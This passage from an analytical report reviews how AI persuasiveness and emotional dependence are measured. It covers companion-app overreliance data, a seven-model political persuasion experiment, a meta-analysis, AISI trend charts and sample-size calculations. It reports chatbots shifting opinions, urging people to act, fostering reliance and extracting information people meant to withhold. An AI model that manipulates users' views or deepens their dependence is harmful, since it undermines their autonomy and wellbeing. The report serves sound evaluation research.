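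The tests simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide. How a model treats these users is important, but it is weak evidence of how the model treats a healthy person who is slowly giving up evenings with friends to talk to it.

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied companionship directly in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, examining both the user's and the chatbot's sides of the conversation. Their taxonomy separates emotional overreliance, which is a way of using the AI, from relational harm, which is a bad consequence. They define overreliance as reliance that is compulsive, excludes other people or weakens a person's autonomy, so frequent use and affection are not enough to qualify.

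The researchers applied the taxonomy to 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, another companion app. They had removed histories that consisted only of fictional role-play, since a character's despair may not be the user's. At least one of 14 behaviours related to overreliance appeared in 63.2 per cent of the histories (72), and visible harm appeared in 10.5 per cent (12). At least 60 histories therefore showed signs of overreliance without visible harm.

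The 63.2 per cent and OpenAI's 0.15 per cent measure very different things. Nguyen and colleagues studied people who had chosen a companion app, and counted a history if a relevant behaviour appeared in it even once. Only 9.8 per cent of these users' messages contained one. OpenAI's figure covers everyone who uses a general chatbot in a week, most of them for practical tasks.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether openly available language models could detect the 14 behaviours automatically. The models detected 12 of them satisfactorily in at least one set-up, though not necessarily the same set-up for all 12. This is encouraging for companies that want to monitor whole conversations, but some behaviours occurred in so few users that the result may not carry over to other people.

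The standard of comparison was how five people had labelled the same transcripts. Agreement with them shows that a model can label a conversation roughly as a person would, but not that the people it flags are worse off a month later, because "harm" here means harm visible in the text. Half of the donors whose records had usable dates also had histories spanning no more than a few hours, which is too short to see reliance develop.

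### Why a good reply does not keep users independent

These tests assess only the model's replies, so they provide no evidence that a model which always points users towards friends and family will keep them from becoming dependent. A developer might reasonably hope that it will, but a user can agree with a kind reminder that people matter and still keep talking to the chatbot for hours.

The reminder might even make the chatbot more appealing. OpenAI's example of a good reply is warm and attentive, and includes "I can be here anytime". In AISI's trial, warmth was part of what made people more attached to a model, and discussing emotions increased their reliance on it more than its manner did. A model could pass every item in OpenAI's test and still increase both attachment and reliance.

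Dependence also builds over many conversations. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a long series of supportive replies could reinforce someone's withdrawal from other people, even though a single such reply may be appropriate. OpenAI's simulated conversations are longer than its original test cases, but each is still a single conversation. The company has separately worked on helping ChatGPT recognise danger that emerges only gradually. It described that work as focused on self-harm and harm to others, and did not list emotional reliance among the areas it might add.

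OpenAI could test the link between replies and dependence with methods it already uses. When it tries a new model on some users before a full release, it could randomly assign people to the new or existing model, keep them on it for several months, and invite both groups to answer a short survey about how often they see friends and how they would feel without ChatGPT. If the model with the higher pass rate on the reliance test left people less dependent, the score would be a useful early warning for later models. If both groups were equally dependent, the test would still show whether a model replies appropriately, but it would be a poor basis for claims about users' wellbeing.

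## Comparing results across models and years

OpenAI's warning against comparing scores from different documents also applies to persuasion experiments. If a 2026 model shifts people's opinions more than a 2024 model did, the newer model may be more persuasive, or the researchers may have used easier issues, different instructions or different participants. The simplest way to rule out the other explanations is to test several models at the same time and randomly assign participants to them.

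### Seven models side by side

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in two experiments with a total of 19,145 people from Prolific. The first, in August 2025, covered Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. The second, in November, covered Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 again.

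Each participant considered one of two American issues: whether to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, or whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. In August the chatbots always argued against the wage rise and for the lower fees, but in November they argued against the participant's existing view. A typical conversation lasted seven turns, and the chatbot wrote 600 to 750 words. The models refused to persuade in only one conversation, so refusals barely affected the scores.

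People answered on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted how many took the chatbot's side. Talking to a chatbot raised support for the lower fees by 20.3 percentage points compared with a placebo group. A 43-second campaign video raised it by 13.5 points. The size of the chatbots' lead depends partly on the scoring. Their effect was 50 per cent larger than the video's by that count, but 37 per cent larger on the full five-point scale.

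On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points. A technical fault replaced the campaign video with a blank page, so the team used a result from its own earlier experiment, in which a video had an effect of 9.7 points. When the researchers reweighted the earlier sample to resemble the new one, the video's estimated effect fell to 5.9 points. The chatbots' effect was larger than both estimates, but reweighting cut the video's effect by about two-fifths even though the two samples differed only modestly in age, politics and other traits.

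Averaged over all conditions, the Claude models were the most persuasive in both experiments and Grok 4 was generally the least. In November the effects were 18.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. The top and bottom of this ranking are more certain than the middle. On the minimum wage, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led Grok 4 by 6.0 points, and the margin of error is about 4 points by a rough calculation. Its lead over GPT-5 was only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance.

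### One prompt, opposite effects

Chen and colleagues gave half of the chatbots a plain instruction to persuade and the other half the exact information prompt that had worked best in the 2025 UK experiment. They found that the information prompt had no benefit on average, because it made some models more persuasive and others less.

| Model | Tested | Effect with plain prompt (points) | Effect with information prompt (points) |
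|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | August | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | August | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | August | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 | August | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | November | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | November | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 | November | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The clearest result is the harm to OpenAI's models, which lost 4.4 points in August and 9.4 in November. Claude and Grok each gained less than a point in August, too little to distinguish from zero.

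The ranking of models was fairly stable across the two issues but not across the two prompts, although Chen and colleagues describe it as stable. In November, GPT-5 came first with the plain prompt and last with the information prompt, so an evaluator who used only one prompt would have reached a very different conclusion about GPT-5 depending on which one they chose. Someone trying to misuse a model would presumably look for the prompt that worked best with it, so a model's best score is more relevant to risk than its average. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were level on their best scores.

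The same problem could affect the contests against debaters and canvassers in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, where every AI persuader led with information. If that strategy affects GPT-5.4 as it did GPT-5, the contests understated how persuasive GPT-5.4 can be.

To look for an explanation, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. People's opinions moved most in conversations where the chatbot urged them to act, for instance by phoning a state representative, and GPT-5 did this unusually often with the plain prompt. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with persuasion. That conflicts with the British findings on claim density, but both results are correlations. Chatbots may also urge action mainly when people are already changing their minds, which could explain the association even if the urging has no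 effect.

### What an average of seven studies hides

Researchers who can't test models side by side can try to combine existing studies. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled 12 estimates from seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour (95 per cent interval −0.05 to 0.09). On a 100-point opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25, that would be half a point.

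The average describes few of the individual studies well. About 76 per cent of the variation between the estimates reflected real differences rather than chance. The AI persuaders ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the human persuaders ranged from people who wrote health messages to people arguing live for a bonus. Seven of the 12 estimates came from single written messages and five from conversations, on subjects that included vaccination, politics and quiz questions. An average near zero is therefore compatible with AI being much more persuasive than humans in some settings and less persuasive in others. It also doesn't contradict the results of the later contests, which used newer models and only conversations.

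Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the design of the conversation and the topic explained the variation between studies. None of the three was statistically significant alone, but together they accounted for 82 per cent of the variation. Conversations were more persuasive than single messages, and people were easier to persuade about health than about politics. However, the researchers estimated six numbers from 12 results, so the close fit could be due to chance, and they warn of overfitting. Their analysis also ranked GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4 after adjusting for the other factors, which is hard to believe.

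They also added the studies to the average one at a time, from oldest to newest. The earliest favoured humans slightly, and the average moved towards a tie as they added newer ones. AI may have become more persuasive, but the newer studies also used more conversations, and there are too few studies to separate the two changes.

The researchers excluded four otherwise suitable studies because basic statistics were still missing after they wrote to the authors. Publishing the average, standard deviation and number of people in each group would avoid such exclusions with almost no extra work.

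### How AISI's trends report builds its trends

Trends should be easier to measure when a single organisation tests models year after year. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. It charts hacking and biology skills by model release date, with a line for the best model so far. In these charts, for example, success on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9 per cent in late 2023 to 50 per cent in 2025.

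The persuasion chart is different because its horizontal axis is training compute. Its data come from the 2025 UK experiment, which took about six months, so the chart can show whether models with more compute are more persuasive, but not whether persuasion rose from one year to the next. Compute cannot be used as a substitute for date either, because the two versions of GPT-4o are plotted at the same compute but have different dates and scores.

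AISI states that persuasiveness increases with scale in both proprietary and open models, but Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable trend among models post-trained by their developers.

The report doesn't name the models or companies in its charts, because AISI wants to show broad trends without ranking products. For persuasion, readers can find the names in the original study. Where AISI hasn't published such a study, outsiders can't tell whether a later edition has retested the same model, or compare a score with the developer's own results.

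Charts that do use dates can also mislead if they plot a later version of a model at the model's first release date. AISI dates every model this way and acknowledges that doing so may understate the pace of improvement. On such a chart, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o would appear in 2024, as if the model had reached its higher score then.

The report has no per-model score for emotional dependence. The figures from its companionship survey and the Character.AI outage could rise because more people use chatbots, even if no chatbot had become more likely to cause dependence. A company could also release a much more habit-forming model, and the survey would not show it until many people had switched to it.

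AISI has come closer to a true series by running the same hidden-information game on 35 models released from 2024 to 2026. A higher score for newer models is therefore good evidence that they have become better at the game, but weaker evidence about persuasion. Working out what someone is hiding is a different skill from changing their mind, and the nine automated tests showed that a result on one test of influence can be a poor guide to results on another. Gausen reported related work in which 16,000 people played social deduction games and had a reason to withhold information from an AI. The models were better than humans at extracting it.

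### Why 11.8 and 13.9 points do not show growth

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points in the 2025 UK experiment. AI averaged 13.9 points in the first two studies of the later contests with human experts. Both figures come from British policy issues and a 100-point scale, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to conclude that AI became 2.1 points more persuasive in about a year.

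| | 2025 UK experiment | Contests with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Persuader | One version of GPT-4o | Several leading models |
| Instructions | One of eight strategies, at random | Lead with information |
| Issues | Hundreds of policy positions | Ten positions, picked by expert debaters |
| Typical conversation | 9 minutes | 14 minutes |
| What people knew | They might talk to an AI | Their partner might be a human or an AI |
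| Date | Spring 2025 | From October 2025 |

The instructions alone could account for the gap. With the information prompt, the same version of GPT-4o scored 15.4 points, although some of those conversations also used the reward model. These results don't establish that AI became more persuasive, or less persuasive, as matching only the prompts would suggest. The debaters chose positions they expected to argue well, and the longer conversations gave the AI more time to make its case.

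Each control group shows only what would have happened without persuasion, on its own issues and among its own participants, so the control groups can't be used to work out what GPT-4o would have scored on the ten issues in the contests.

A model's measured persuasiveness also depends on which side it argues for. In the November experiment by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5's effect was 20.9 points when it argued for the two left-leaning policies and 11.9 points when it argued against them. The researchers couldn't tell whether the arguments for the policies were stronger or the people who heard them were easier to persuade. Either way, a study with more left-leaning positions could find a higher average effect for the same model.

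Identical scores can measure different things. Grok 4 also scored 11.8 in that experiment, but its score means that about 12 more people in every hundred took the chatbot's side, while GPT-4o's 11.8 is an average movement along a scale. In the August results, the chatbots' effect on support for lower college fees was 20.3 points when measured as a share of people, but about 14 points out of 100 when measured as an average movement (0.569 on a scale with four steps).

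### Models and people that change between tests

Using the same issues and prompts every year would remove many of these differences, but a model can change under the same name, as GPT-4o did. An evaluator therefore needs to record the exact model version and the date of every conversation. If a company changes a model in the middle of an experiment, the score averages results from two versions.

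Companies also retire models. Once a proprietary model is gone, nobody outside the company can test it again, so researchers may be unable to answer a question that occurs to them a year later. For example, a technical fault prevented Chen and colleagues from saving GPT-4.1's August conversations. To find out why the information prompt hurt GPT-4.1's performance, they would have to rerun the experiment while OpenAI still offered the model.

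The public changes too. People who use chatbots every day may learn to resist them, as people did after a short training in the MakeMePay experiment, or may come to trust them more. If models became 2 points more persuasive over a year while people became 2 points harder to persuade, an annual experiment would find no change. That result would fairly describe how much influence AI had that year, but it would hide the improvement in the models.

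Members of survey sites such as Prolific may change faster than other people because researchers keep recruiting them for studies of AI. Issues change too. A chatbot has much less room to change people's views on a disputed law once parliament passes it or support for it climbs to 90 per cent.

Automated tests avoid some of this, because an evaluator can store an open model and use it for years as the model to be persuaded. But a developer that revises its test cases or grader, as OpenAI has done, can no longer compare new results with earlier ones.

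### The price of a precise ranking

Leading models often differ by only a point or two. The formula for the smallest difference that the OpenAI and MIT trial could detect also works in reverse. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* points, the number of people per model is roughly

*n* = 2 × 2.8² × SD² / *d*².

SD is the standard deviation, which was 25 points in the example about nuclear power. Researchers can reduce it by adjusting for each person's opinion before the conversation. If the ratings before and after have a correlation of 0.6, the remaining spread is 25 × √(1 − 0.6²) = 20 points. Detecting a 1-point difference then takes

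2 × 7.84 × 400 / 1 ≈ 6,300 people per model.

| Difference to detect | People per model |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 6,300 |
| 2 points | 1,570 |
| 3 points | 700 |
| 5 points | 250 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of people needed. Comparing ten models to within one point would take 63,000 people, before adding a control group. The 2025 UK experiment, the largest of its kind, collected 76,977 responses in total. An evaluator with a smaller budget could still sort models into broad groups, or check whether a new model is several points more persuasive than the last one, which may be enough for a release decision.

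Recruiting more people doesn't make up for having too few issues. Chen and colleagues had thousands of participants, but only two issues and two sides of each. Their margins of error for a model's average across the four combinations of issue and side were 6 to 10 points, mostly because the effects varied so much between combinations. With 50 issues and the same number of people, they would have measured each model's average effect more precisely, though with less precise results for each issue.

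### Rerunning an old model beside each new one

The surest way to measure progress is to retest the old model alongside each new one, using the same issues, prompts and people. If the old model is no longer available, a third model tested in both the old and new experiments can link their results.

Grok 4 can play this role between the two experiments by Chen and colleagues. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 15.9 points in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 16.7 in November, an apparent gain of 0.8. But Grok 4's score fell from 12.7 to 10.7. A likely reason is that the November chatbots always had to argue against the participant's own view, and on both sides of the issue. Comparing each Claude model with Grok 4 allows for that change:

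- Claude's lead in August: 15.9 − 12.7 = 3.2 points
- Claude's lead in November: 16.7 − 10.7 = 6.0 points
- Estimated gain from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5: 6.0 − 3.2 = 2.8 points

The linked estimate is more than three times the apparent gain. It is also less precise, because it depends on four scores instead of two. A rough calculation gives a margin of error of 4 to 5 points, so the newer Claude may not have been more persuasive. Detecting a 1-point gain through a link like this would require about 12,600 people per model, twice as many as a direct comparison.

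The method assumes that xAI did not change Grok 4 between August and November, and that the new design lowered both companies' scores equally. Grok 4 argued for a higher minimum wage only in November. If it is unusually bad at arguing for that position, part of Claude's larger lead comes from Grok's weakness. Testing a second model in both experiments would provide a check. If linking the experiments through each model gave a gain of about 3 points, the estimate would be more believable. If one gave 3 and the other −2, the experiments would be too different to link.

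An open model makes the best link between studies, because researchers can keep a copy that no company can change or withdraw. Llama 3.1 405B, which has already been used in British persuasion experiments, would be a reasonable choice. A recorded campaign video could serve the same purpose. If people's reactions to an unchanged model or video weakened over the years, on issues where opinion had not otherwise changed, this would also be direct evidence that the public was becoming harder to persuade.

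Comparing every model with the same permanent link is better than comparing each model only with its predecessor. With 6,300 people per model, a single comparison has a margin of error of about 0.7 points. Over a chain of four comparisons, the margin grows to 0.7 × √4 = 1.4 points, and it keeps growing with each new model. With a permanent link, the margin between any two models is 0.7 × √2, or about 1 point, however many years separate them.

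### Why month-long trials are harder to repeat

The same approach could show whether newer chatbots cause more emotional dependence, but each participant would have to spend far more time. A conversation in the 2025 UK persuasion experiment took about nine minutes, while AISI's trial of friendly and cold models took about two and a half hours of each person's time. With 6,300 people per model, measuring emotional dependence would take roughly 15,750 hours for each model, compared with 945 hours for persuasion.

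A trial needs that many people to detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, or 1 point on a measure with a standard deviation of 20. AISI's results suggest that effects on loneliness and wellbeing may be about that small. Differences in attachment are larger, such as the 6-point gap in sadness between users of AISI's friend-like and tool-like versions. If those ratings have a standard deviation of 30, a trial could detect that gap with about 400 people per model. Evaluators could therefore track attachment across chatbot generations with far fewer people than they would need to track harm.

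The model also has to stay the same for a month. AISI could guarantee this because it ran an open model itself. A trial of ChatGPT in the summer of 2026 would have been hard to fit between OpenAI's updates. OpenAI might also have replaced the model by the time the researchers had analysed the results. To link one trial to the next, researchers would have to give hundreds of people an outdated chatbot for four weeks, and those who found it duller than the one on their phone might drop out.

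Participants' existing chatbot use also makes trials harder to compare. Someone who already confides in a chatbot every night may react differently to a second one, and the number of such people could change between trials. Researchers can ask about earlier use and compare people with similar histories. But participants in the control group can open ChatGPT at any time, so as chatbots spread, it will become harder to find people who actually go the month without using one.
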